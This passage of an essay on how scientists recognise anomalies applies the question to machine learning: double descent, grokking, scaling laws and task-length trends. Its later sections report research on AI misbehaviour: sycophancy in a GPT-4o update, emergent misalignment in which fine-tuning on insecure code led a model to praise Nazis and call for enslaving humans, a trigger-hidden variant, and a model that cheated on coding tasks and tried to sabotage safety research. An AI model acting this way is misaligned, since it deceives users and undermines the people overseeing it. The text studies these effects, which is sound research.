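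The averages come from only 13 anomalies and three people. They are also partly circular, because a scientist who keeps returning to a feature is more likely to say something that leads the researchers to classify it as anomalous. The averages also depend on how the researchers divided the sessions. In an earlier report on the same recordings, *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data* (Trickett, Trafton and colleagues 2001), an episode ended when the scientists turned to another feature rather than when they changed the display. On that measure, the physicist's average for anomalies was 3.0 instead of 5.0.

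### Seven responses to an anomaly

Chinn and Brewer (1992), in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, proposed that people can respond to a result that contradicts their theory in seven ways. They illustrated each with an example from the history of science:

| Response | Does the person accept the result? | Does the theory change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | After the rise of thermodynamics, scientists stopped mentioning old reports that hot water freezes faster than cold, until a Tanzanian student rediscovered the effect |
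| Rejecting | No, and gives a reason | No | Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft each dismissed the other's measurements of the electron's charge because of the methods used |
| Excluding | Perhaps, but thinks it belongs to another field | No | Most nineteenth-century theorists treated Brownian motion as someone else's problem |
| Holding in abeyance | Yes, but cannot explain it yet | No | André-Marie Ampère left one of his own electrical experiments unexplained for over two years |
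| Reinterpreting | Yes | No | Some geologists attributed the iridium in a clay layer from the end of the dinosaurs' age to seepage from the rock above, not to a meteor |
| Changing a minor part | Yes | Slightly | An opponent of Galileo admitted that the moon had mountains, but said that a transparent crystal sphere enclosed them |
| Changing the theory | Yes | Yes | Chemists gave up phlogiston for Lavoisier's theory of oxygen |

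Someone who rejects, excludes or reinterprets a result must have noticed it. But Chinn and Brewer define ignoring a result as giving no sign of having come across it, which includes both people who never noticed the conflict and people who noticed it and kept quiet. The history of hot water does not show which happened. Psychology experiments seldom help either because, as Chinn and Brewer point out, their designers usually make contradictory data very hard to ignore.

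For Kuhn's claim, it matters whether scientists fail to notice an anomaly or notice it and set it aside. Priestley failed to notice one when he first tested oxygen, and exact expectations might have helped him. The astronomers puzzled by Mercury's orbit already had exact expectations and knew of the anomaly, but they waited because they trusted Newton's theory.

Chinn and Brewer tested how the firmness of a belief affects people's responses to anomalies. They had 54 undergraduates read that a meteor had killed the dinosaurs. Some read five pages of varied evidence for the theory, and others read only about the iridium. All then read evidence against it. According to Baker, those who had read more supporting evidence were less likely to abandon the theory. The experiment tested how people respond to an anomaly, not whether they notice one, because everyone was shown the contrary evidence.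 The result may also apply poorly to working scientists. Baker found that the immunologists were rarely strongly committed to any one theory, although one was reluctant to abandon a theory he had fully worked out. Brewer and Chinn acknowledged in *Scientists' Responses to Anomalous Data* (1994) that much of the research in this area used undergraduates and children.

### The missing comparison

The studies of working scientists also reveal little about what proportion of anomalies scientists miss, though they show that scientists usually pay attention to the ones they notice. Dunbar's group counted a result as unexpected if the researcher had predicted something else or expressed surprise, and Trickett and colleagues recorded only the features that the scientists mentioned. None of these researchers searched the raw data for anomalies that everyone had missed.

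None of these studies compares groups that have a strong shared theory with groups that have a weak one. Fugelsang and colleagues combined the results from their three laboratories because the results were so similar, and left the effect of the scientists' field to future research. Trickett and colleagues could not compare the pair of astronomers with the lone physicist because their data differed. All the scientists were well trained and worked in established fields, so the studies can't show how much their shared theory contributed.

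Dunbar comes closest to such a comparison, but compares assumptions within the same laboratories. Early in a project, researchers ignored a surprise if it contradicted only a working assumption they had made to get the experiment going, but pursued it if it contradicted a central assumption of their field. Late in a project, they pursued both kinds. This suggests that widely shared expectations make an early surprise seem more important. However, Dunbar does not say how many results this pattern rests on, and the pattern concerns which surprises researchers pursued after noticing them.

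## Unexpected findings about how neural networks learn

Machine learning researchers have no settled theory of why neural networks work as well as they do. Some findings still surprise them, because they have formed expectations from textbooks, working habits and past results.

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program changes the parameters in many small steps to reduce the network's error on examples with known answers. Researchers then test the network on examples it has not seen. If it does well on the training examples but badly on the new ones, it has overfitted, meaning it memorised details peculiar to the training set instead of learning a general pattern.

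Textbooks taught that as a model gets more parameters, its error on new data first falls and then rises. A very small model can't capture the pattern, and a very large one also fits the noise, so the error curve is U-shaped. One standard textbook warned that a model with no training error is "overfit to the training data and will typically generalize poorly". This expectation was vague about where error would be lowest, but people held it firmly enough to choose their models by it.

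### The second descent

By 2017, contrary to the textbooks, common advice was to make a network large enough to fit its training data perfectly. Such networks often did well on new data too. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018; journal version 2019) tried to account for both the textbook view and the success of these networks by extending the textbook curve to much larger models.

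In one experiment, Belkin and colleagues trained a simple model on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and kept adding features, each with its own parameter. The error on new images fell and then rose, as the textbooks predicted. It peaked when the number of features equalled the number of images, which was when the model could first fit every training example. At this peak, the model was useless for telling digits apart. As they added more features, the error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent and also found it in small neural networks and in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

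Ordinary linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n training examples and p features, the features are independent and normally distributed, and the fitting method picks the smallest coefficients that give the best fit. Noise in the training answers then increases the average squared error on new data by this multiple of the noise's variance:

p / (n − p − 1) if p is less than n − 1

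n / (p − n − 1) if p is greater than n + 1

| Features (with 100 examples) | Extra error from noise |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

When p is close to n, the model can only just pass through every point, and doing so takes huge coefficients. With many more features, it can fit the same points in countless ways, and the method produces a fit with small coefficients. Belkin and colleagues fitted curves to ten points and found that the overall size of the coefficients, suitably scaled, fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000. The table leaves out the error from any pattern the model misses, so it explains the peak but not how low the error finally goes.

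### How ordinary practice hid the curve

Belkin and colleagues suggested several reasons why people might have missed double descent. Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features and never reached the peak in test error. Those who used more flexible models almost always smoothed them, which flattens the peak. People who trained neural networks normally quit training as soon as the error on held-out data stopped improving, which has much the same effect.

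The peak is also narrow. In their experiment with a small neural network and 4,000 digits, it came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 units in the network's middle layer. Someone who tried 10, 100 and 1,000 units could easily have missed it and concluded that bigger networks are better. A network trained on the much larger ImageNet photo collection would need about a billion parameters to reach the peak, more than many networks of the time had.

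Early stopping rests on an instrumental expectation, like Priestley's test of air. People stopped training early because the textbook curve led them to expect that further training would do harm. By stopping, they missed the chance to find out whether it did.

### Curves from 1989

Double descent had been observed before Belkin and colleagues reported it in 2019. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020), a short letter replying to them, lists earlier sightings. In 1989 F. Vallet and two colleagues found the peak with artificial data. They varied the number of examples rather than the size of the model, but the peak depends on the ratio between the two. In 1990 the physicist Manfred Opper and his colleagues proved that, in certain cases, performance improves on either side of the peak. In 2000 Robert Duin published curves from real data that look much like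 the 2019 curves.

Loog and colleagues don't explain why the field took so little notice, but their history suggests some reasons. The physicists plotted error against the ratio of examples to parameters and published in physics journals, which few people who trained networks would have read. The early results also concerned linear methods. Vallet's group had already shown that some smoothing helps, and related methods, such as the linear support vector machine, showed no peak. A practical reader could reasonably have thought that the peak was a defect of one technique and that a fix was already known.

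Readers in 1989 also had little reason to care about what lay beyond it. Thirty years later, practitioners were using models there every day and could not reconcile the models' success with the textbooks. The old curves then became important, much as in retrorecognition, although because of a new practice rather than a new theory. Belkin and colleagues had also gone well beyond the earlier work by finding the curve in neural networks and random forests, as Loog and colleagues acknowledged.

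This history supports Kuhn's view that a result counts as an anomaly for a community only when it conflicts with something the community relies on. Opper's group could derive the peak, so it was not an anomaly for them. The history gives much less support to the idea that shared expectations help people notice violations quickly, since the U-shaped curve stayed in the textbooks throughout those thirty years despite published counterexamples.

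### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), a group at OpenAI, reported a stranger case in *Grokking*. They trained small networks to fill in tables of arithmetic. One table gave the results of division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. They trained the network on half of the 9,312 entries and tested it on the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

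Within 1,000 training steps, the network answered almost all the training examples correctly. On the entries withheld from training, it did little better than guessing until about 100,000 steps, and it needed nearly a million to get almost all of them right. Power and colleagues named this late success grokking. It was most pronounced when the network had barely enough examples to learn from. When training used 25 to 30 per cent of another table, removing one percentage point of the examples lengthened the median training time by 40 to 50 per cent. If that rate held across the range, going from 30 to 25 per cent would multiply the time by 5 to 8.

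According to Power and colleagues, practitioners were used to small gains in accuracy after the loss, a finer measure of error, had stopped improving, but regarded a second descent in the loss as unusual. Their paper does not describe the moment of discovery. Two of Power's colleagues, Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, told MIT Technology Review in 2024 that they had accidentally left some runs going for days instead of hours. They would normally have given up after seeing the networks memorise sums and fail on new ones.

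On the division table, the loss on hidden entries got steadily worse between about 100 and 100,000 steps. By the usual standards, it would have been sensible to stop training then. The experiment could have continued only by accident or because someone deliberately ignored those standards. A similar lapse may have led to the discovery of the Leyden jar.

Anyone in the field who saw the result could tell that it was odd. It broke only a loose expectation, that performance on new data roughly follows performance on the training data. But the break was very large, and the task was very clean. Random guessing gets about 1 per cent of the answers right and perfect learning gets 100, so nobody needed a careful estimate of the errors to recognise the change.

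The improvement looks sudden partly because accuracy counts an answer as correct only when the network ranks it above all 96 wrong ones, which can hide gradual progress inside the network. Researchers who later examined the inner workings of such networks found measures that improve more steadily.

Researchers have since proposed several explanations. *Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to a mismatch between the parameter settings that suit the training examples and those that suit new ones. It also reports grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but in a weaker form and with a somewhat unusual set-up. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) cites other accounts, including ones based on the efficiency of circuits inside the network, on a switch between two styles of learning, and on random noise that moves the network out of a stable but poor state. These accounts may be partly compatible,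 but none has become standard. Researchers did not need any of them to recognise grokking as an anomaly.

### Whether there was anything to explain

Two papers from 2025 questioned how much attention such findings deserve. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, by the computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), is the broader critique and argues that double descent and related puzzles never required a new theory. Wilson reproduces them with simple models, including a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power. The fitting method penalises higher powers more heavily, so the polynomial uses them only when lower powers don't fit the data well. It can fit pure noise perfectly and still find a simple curve when there is one. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a hard limit on the model's size.

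He also points to mathematical guarantees that rest on ideas several decades old. For a model that gets a fraction of its answers wrong, one of them can be written as

error on new data ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

Here n is the number of training examples, C is the number of bits needed to store the compressed model, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. Suppose a network makes no errors on 50,000 training images and δ is 0.05. If the network compresses to 1,000 bytes, its error on new images is at most 24 per cent. If it compresses only to 100,000 bytes, the limit is 235 per cent, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100 per cent. Wilson cites work that obtained a limit of 16.6 per cent for a network with millions of parameters on a standard set of small photographs.

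Wilson's case against calling double descent a mystery of neural networks is strong, especially as Opper's group had analysed it by 1990. But a theory can fit a result without having led anyone to expect it. The guarantee sets a ceiling on error, and researchers calculate it after training, when they can measure how far the network compresses. Someone in 2015 would not have expected a peak at 40,000 parameters from the guarantee alone. Wilson also leaves open why larger networks tend towards simpler solutions, which is much of what puzzled people.

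The same result can be an anomaly for textbook readers but routine for specialists who know better theory. Wilson describes the view he opposes as mainstream and blames textbooks for leaving out what was already known. If he is right, the surprise of 2019 came from a mistaken shared expectation that some researchers could have corrected.

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, accept that the findings are surprising and ask whether they matter. They point out that double descent generally does not appear when researchers measure how large language models improve with size, and that attempts to find ordinary grokking in realistic settings have failed. A third popular finding, the lottery ticket hypothesis, holds that a large untrained network contains a small one that would do just as well if trained alone. Nobody has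 found a practical way to pick out the small network in advance, and Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the idea with Michael Carbin, has said people should no longer work on it as a research area.

Despite these limits, the three original papers had collected 7,272 citations by June 2025. Jeffares and van der Schaar think much of this research offers narrow explanations of a single curiosity, and would rather use such cases to test broad theories of learning. Kuhn also warned against pursuing every anomaly, but he expected scientists to judge which ones mattered by their paradigm. Where there is no paradigm, Jeffares and van der Schaar propose choosing anomalies by their practical usefulness.

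Jeffares and van der Schaar's own examples show that usefulness is hard to judge in advance. Work on grokking led one group to find numerical errors in softmax, a calculation used in nearly every modern language model, and to devise a more stable version. Double descent prompted researchers to reconsider what a model's size means. Jeffares and van der Schaar count these benefits in favour of their approach, but researchers would have missed some of them if they had ignored grokking and double descent from the start.

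### Scaling laws

People who build large language models do have precise expectations, and they get them by fitting curves to past results. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is its average surprise at the true next token, measured as −ln p. A scaling law predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training text. The best-known one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, is

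L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations.

Hoffmann's group fitted the law to more than 400 models, most of them far smaller than the one in the second row below:

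| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.58 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives the right token should rise from about 7.6 to 14.4 per cent with 4,900 times the computation. These figures don't come from a theory of language or learning, but they are precise enough for a result to contradict them. Suppose an engineer trains the larger model and gets a loss of 2.00 instead of the predicted 1.94. If she knows from experience that such predictions are good to about 0.02, she will look for a fault in the data or the code, because the gap is three times the uncertainty.

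That is probably the right response in most cases, but she can learn little from the formula except that something may be wrong. She could use a theory with a mechanism to work out which part might have failed, whereas a fitted curve has only constants to adjust. The curve also covers a limited range of conditions. The model in the second row has 20 training tokens per parameter, which is far from the region where double descent occurs, so years of smooth results from such models would give no warning of the peak.

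A scaling law also leaves out what most people want to know, which is what a model with a loss of 1.94 can do.

### The trend in task length

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon in its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. As described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each model several times on a large set of mostly software tasks, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

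When METR plotted the horizons of leading models released since 2019, the points lay close to an exponential with a doubling time of about seven months. METR chose an exponential because it fitted better than the alternatives. No theory implied that the horizon should double at regular intervals, but people soon began to use the trend to make forecasts and to notice departures from it. In August 2025, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

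In January 2026, the best measured time horizon for an AI model was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 because progress might have sped up. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she judged her software forecasts much too conservative, because a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader had a time horizon of about 12 hours.

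The old trend would have given about 6.4 hours for that model. The 95 per cent interval for the measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so this one result was compatible with no change in the trend, and Cotra warned against taking the figure literally. The trend gave her a precise prediction, but METR had too few long tasks to test it, even though METR (2026) had just raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May, METR described any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable on its website.

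In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks in the update and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

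A forecaster who projects such growth has to choose which past period to extrapolate from. Over 13 months, a five-hour horizon grows to about 18 hours if it doubles every seven months, but to about 38 hours if it doubles every 135 days, as it did in 2025.

When progress seemed to speed up, nobody had to defend the seven-month trend. Greenblatt estimated a faster rate, and Cotra set her forecast above the old line. A fitted trend can be as precise as a theory, but people hold it much less firmly because none of their other beliefs depend on it. They can therefore accept a deviation quickly, but they may also adjust their next estimate without asking why the deviation happened.

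An apparent trend can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A burst of apparent progress could come from measuring difficulty in human time. The doubling time seems more robust. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, it changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder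 tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

METR's main tasks also have answers that a program can check. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, though the newest models came closer than those of a year before. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google, using an 80 per cent success rate for all of them. The projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

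Naam concludes that the charts are wrong, which follows if they are forecasts of everyday research work, as some people have used them. But METR describes its tasks as cleaner than real work and had already found that models do worse on messier ones, so some gap was to be expected. No theory relates success on clean tasks to success on messy ones, so nobody can say how large the gap should be or whether a factor of 33 is an anomaly.

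## Unexpected behaviour in language models

Scaling laws predict how well a language model will guess the next word, but not whether it will flatter its users or give them dangerous advice. No accepted theory covers that kind of behaviour. People instead base their expectations on model specifications, earlier models, what they know about human beings and, occasionally, researchers' written forecasts.

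A model specification is a developer's published description of how it wants its model to behave. Testers can compare the model's answers with the specification, but the document states aims rather than predictions. A developer may even write a rule against a habit because it expects training to produce one.

People expect a new version of a model to write much like the last one, which gives them something closer to a prediction. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it had become overfamiliar. A safety researcher who kept seeing the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in its answers suggested that the company's investigation should cover them too. According to Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*, the company found that "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT after the launch, and "gremlin" 52 per cent. Comparison with the previous model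 let the company measure the change, but nobody would have thought to count these words without first having the impression that they were appearing more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that a bug usually shows up in a failed test or a jump in a training measurement, whereas this habit developed gradually over several generations of models. Jocelyn Bell noticed her first pulsar in much the same way, because she remembered having seen such marks before.

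Everyday ideas about people can also make a result look odd. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the AI researcher Owain Evans discusses an experiment in which his team gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers that might be associated with owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model showed the same preference about 60 per cent of the time. The effect was much stronger when both models came from the same original model, so the numbers probably carried no hidden meaning that any reader could learn. Evans remarked that a person who developed a passion for owls would be unlikely to start continuing number sequences differently.

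### Faults and anomalies

A fault is behaviour that a model's makers don't want, while an anomaly is behaviour that nobody predicted. The owl result was an anomaly but not a fault, because a preference for owls breaks no rule and harms nobody.

Some faults in language models are of a kind that people already know about. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the company's specification explicitly discourages such behaviour and that staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time.

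A more detailed specification should help testers find more faults, much as Kuhn thought a more precise paradigm exposes more anomalies. But a fault shows only that training failed to achieve its aim. It reveals a mistake in researchers' understanding of training only if they had expected training to succeed. The same behaviour can be both a fault and an anomaly, and the best-known case came from an experiment on computer code.

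### Training on insecure code

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. In each example, a user who seems to be a novice asks for a simple piece of Python, and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. The team then asked the model neutral questions unrelated to programming.

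In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) recounted that when the team asked the model for three thoughts about humans and AIs, it replied that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. When they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model sometimes listed leading Nazis. The team called the effect emergent misalignment because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many other kinds.

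According to the publisher's news release, in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code 80 per cent of the time and gave bad answers to unrelated questions 20 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for the original model. The rate varied by question, and *Emergent misalignment evident in activations at low*, a commentary on the research, gives a range of 2 to 50 per cent.

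Evans's team varied the training examples to find out what mattered:

| Training examples | Harmful answers to unrelated questions | What the comparison tested |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code with undisclosed flaws | Yes | The original effect |
| Secure code | Almost none | Whether training on any code is enough |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Almost none | Whether the flaws alone are enough |
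| Compliance with harmful requests | Almost none | Whether the model had merely lost its safeguards |
| Number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666 | Yes, if the questions were in a similar format | Whether the effect requires code |
| Insecure code only after a trigger | Yes, but only with the trigger | Whether the effect can stay hidden |

Like the controls in Dunbar's laboratories, these comparisons gave the team a definite expectation without a theory of the effect. They could also rule out explanations. Evans reported in April 2025 that base models, which developers have not yet trained to be polite assistants, also became misaligned. This was evidence against some people's suggestion that the new training had reversed the earlier assistant training.

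Betley and his colleagues found the effect while following up a study of whether models can report behaviour they learned in training. The study had found that they usually can. The team had trained some models on insecure code, and when they asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models rated themselves much lower than before. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary from the time, quotes Betley as explaining that models seemed to describe their learned behaviour pretty well, so when this one described itself as misaligned, the team thought they should check whether it was.

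The expectation behind the discovery was therefore a rule about self-reports that the team had drawn from its own experiments, much as Dufay's expectation about the copal came from his earlier trials. A researcher who thought a model's remarks about itself meant nothing would have had no reason to look further.

It also helped that the answers were so extreme. If an ordinary model praises Hitler in one answer out of 10,000, a single instance carries about 13 bits of surprise, and nobody needs to estimate an error margin to see that something is wrong. But a short test can miss such answers. If a model gives them 20 per cent of the time, someone who asks ten questions has an 11 per cent chance of seeing none. If it gives them 5 per cent of the time, that chance is 60 per cent, and it takes 59 questions to bring it below 5 per cent.

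### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results to measure what they expected. Respondents judged how surprising each outcome would be on a long list of possible outcomes that included the real ones. In the announcement that *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes, Evans reported that respondents found the real results highly surprising overall, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The follow-up *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* concluded from the survey that there was "an alarming gap" in understanding.

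The survey is unusually direct evidence of shared expectations, which historians normally have to infer from what people wrote after a discovery. Because the list also included other plausible results, respondents couldn't just assume that the strangest one was true. But Evans has called it "a little survey", and respondents judged how surprising the results were rather than how probable, so we can't tell from it how unlikely they thought the effect was. Its most striking items were also very specific, so someone might have expected training on insecure code to have some wider bad influence and still have been astonished by an item that mentioned Hitler.

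Evans knew of no theoretical model or argument that had predicted the result. The respondents therefore shared an expectation without an established theory behind it. This counts against the view that only a paradigm can provide the expectations that make an anomaly noticeable. But the survey doesn't show that their expectation would have helped them find the effect, because they judged it only after someone had described it.

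The survey also helped counter hindsight bias. After publication, a number of people online said the result was obvious. When one of them asked why anyone should be surprised, Evans pointed to the survey, and the critic replied that he disagreed with the researchers surveyed. He was entitled to, because the survey recorded other people's predictions, and only a forecast he had written down beforehand could have established his own.

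Another commentator, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, he had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others unpredictably. The prediction was correct, but almost any side effect would have confirmed it, so it gave him no reason to look for this particular one.

### Which parts of the effect others could repeat

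Other groups soon produced the effect with different training. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reported higher rates with other sets of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) extended the effect to reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model's better answers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans described a more realistic experiment at Anthropic. A model learned to cheat on coding tasks in training that closely imitated the company's normal process, then tried to sabotage safety research when staff used it on real code.

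The effect is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both of them very large. Most models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem and kept over 90 per cent of task performance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study that found rates well under 1 per cent. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found the effect in all four of its models with each of three sets of examples, even in one whose original training included extra text about well-behaved AI. Results evidently depend on the combination of model and data, in ways nobody had specified beforehand.

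Some early findings turned out to be artefacts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. But the good and bad examples differed in length, and once the experimenters removed that difference, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. They discovered this through the usual practice of varying one condition at a time, and needed no theory of misalignment to do so.

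It has also become less clear what the anomaly is. *Position* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on unpopular aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, with no malicious content. On the original team's questions, training on aesthetic preferences led to 54 misaligned answers out of 918 coherent ones (5.9 per cent), and training on scatological preferences led to 47 out of 1,039 (4.5 per cent). An earlier study had found 4.0 per cent with insecure code. If harmless data can produce a similar rate, a low rate is poor evidence that a model has learned malice from its training examples. Evans himself is unsure whether the effect of bad taste in films should have the same name.

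*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the overall rate of misaligned answers depends on who or what judges them, the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned, and which questions the experimenters ask. Two models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and a low rate can hide a large change in one behaviour.

### Predicting emergent misalignment

By 2026 researchers could predict part of the effect. Before any fine-tuning, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far the activations for each test prompt were from the average for the training examples. Activations are the numbers that a network computes while it processes a prompt. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to that average tended to get the most harmful answers. The average rank correlation across 12 combinations of model and data was −0.73, where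 −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues' correlation somewhat overstates how well anyone could predict a single answer. They sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the harm scores in groups of up to 20, and reported the layer of each network where the correlation was strongest, although they found the pattern in many layers. The method predicts which prompts a set of examples will affect most, but someone must first suspect that the examples are dangerous.

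Researchers have not agreed on the cause. Evans suggests that training changes the character of the assistant the model plays. A helpful assistant would hardly ever hide flaws in code, but a malicious one might. Each training step therefore makes the assistant a little more malicious, and nothing in the examples counteracts this. Wang and colleagues support this kind of account with features inside the network that seem to represent misaligned characters.

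Li and colleagues reject it. After fine-tuning, the harm in a model's answers depended on the distance from the training examples, but when they instructed a model to play an evil character, it did not. They also rewrote some sets of examples, turning advice into code or code into advice. Presenting the same content as code cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5 per cent. They then tested whether misalignment has the same internal direction in models with different training, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice scored 0.77 in one model, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04.

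These results are strong evidence against the idea that training changes a model's character completely, and in the same way whatever the training data. They are weaker evidence against Evans's version, because he describes a mixture of helpful and malicious characters. His team also found more misalignment when a question resembled the training examples, and a character that appears mainly in familiar settings would produce much the same pattern.

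*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder problem, with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on given data will increase a particular failure, such as deception, by more than harmless fine-tuning would. The researchers tested forecasters on stronger models and new data sets that had not been used to develop the method. Leading language models did poorly when simply asked. Given one case where the failure increased and one where it did not, the best of them would assign the first a higher probability about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

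Chen and colleagues got 80 per cent from a system in which one model reads the data and a simple formula combines its ratings with past results. The formula relies mostly on how broadly the data push a model towards misbehaviour. The system's average squared error was 0.134. About 22 per cent of the test cases showed an increase, so always answering "22 per cent" would have given an error of about 0.172. The improvement over that baseline is real but modest.

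This discovery is still incomplete by Kuhn's standard, because researchers expect the effect but don't yet have a theory that explains it. They expect bad behaviour trained in one narrow area to spread to others, and can partly predict which ones. But the publisher's summary at Nature Asia (2026) still described how it spreads as unclear, and Evans said in the middle of that year that nobody fully understood why the effect occurs in some models and not others.

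### Forecasting the results of experiments

Forecasts could also provide expectations for ordinary experiments if they are precise enough. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five leading models how various changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the effect right for 82 per cent of the 269 changes analysed, and its predictions shared 49 per cent of their variance with the real results.

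With a forecast of that quality, the typical error is √(1 − 0.49), or about 71 per cent, of the standard deviation of results. A result would have to differ from the forecast by about 1.4 standard deviations to reach a z of 2, so even the best of these forecasts would expose only large anomalies. The share of variance predicted also varied greatly between tasks, from 94 per cent for spotting abusive comments to 39 per cent for identifying dog breeds.

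Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated large changes, because when the real improvement was two standard deviations, the forecast was about 1.2 at best. But forecasters who cannot foresee everything will always seem too cautious about cases that turn out to be extreme. Read in the other direction, the same figures suggest that when Opus 5.5 forecast a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. Anyone using its forecasts to look for anomalies should therefore expect slightly smaller effects than it predicts.

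Human researchers may be no better than language models at predicting research results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) compared models with 25 experts on language technology at judging which of two research ideas would work better. Each human forecast combined the views of five experts, who together spent more than 45 minutes on it. Chen and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that language models can match or exceed people at this.

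Recorded forecasts prevent people from adjusting their memories to fit a result, and let researchers count how often results surprise them. But somebody has to think of the question first. Evans's team could put harmful answers about Hitler on its list only because it had already seen them. Forecasts are therefore much more useful for confirming that a known result is anomalous than for finding results nobody has imagined.

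### An update that felt slightly off

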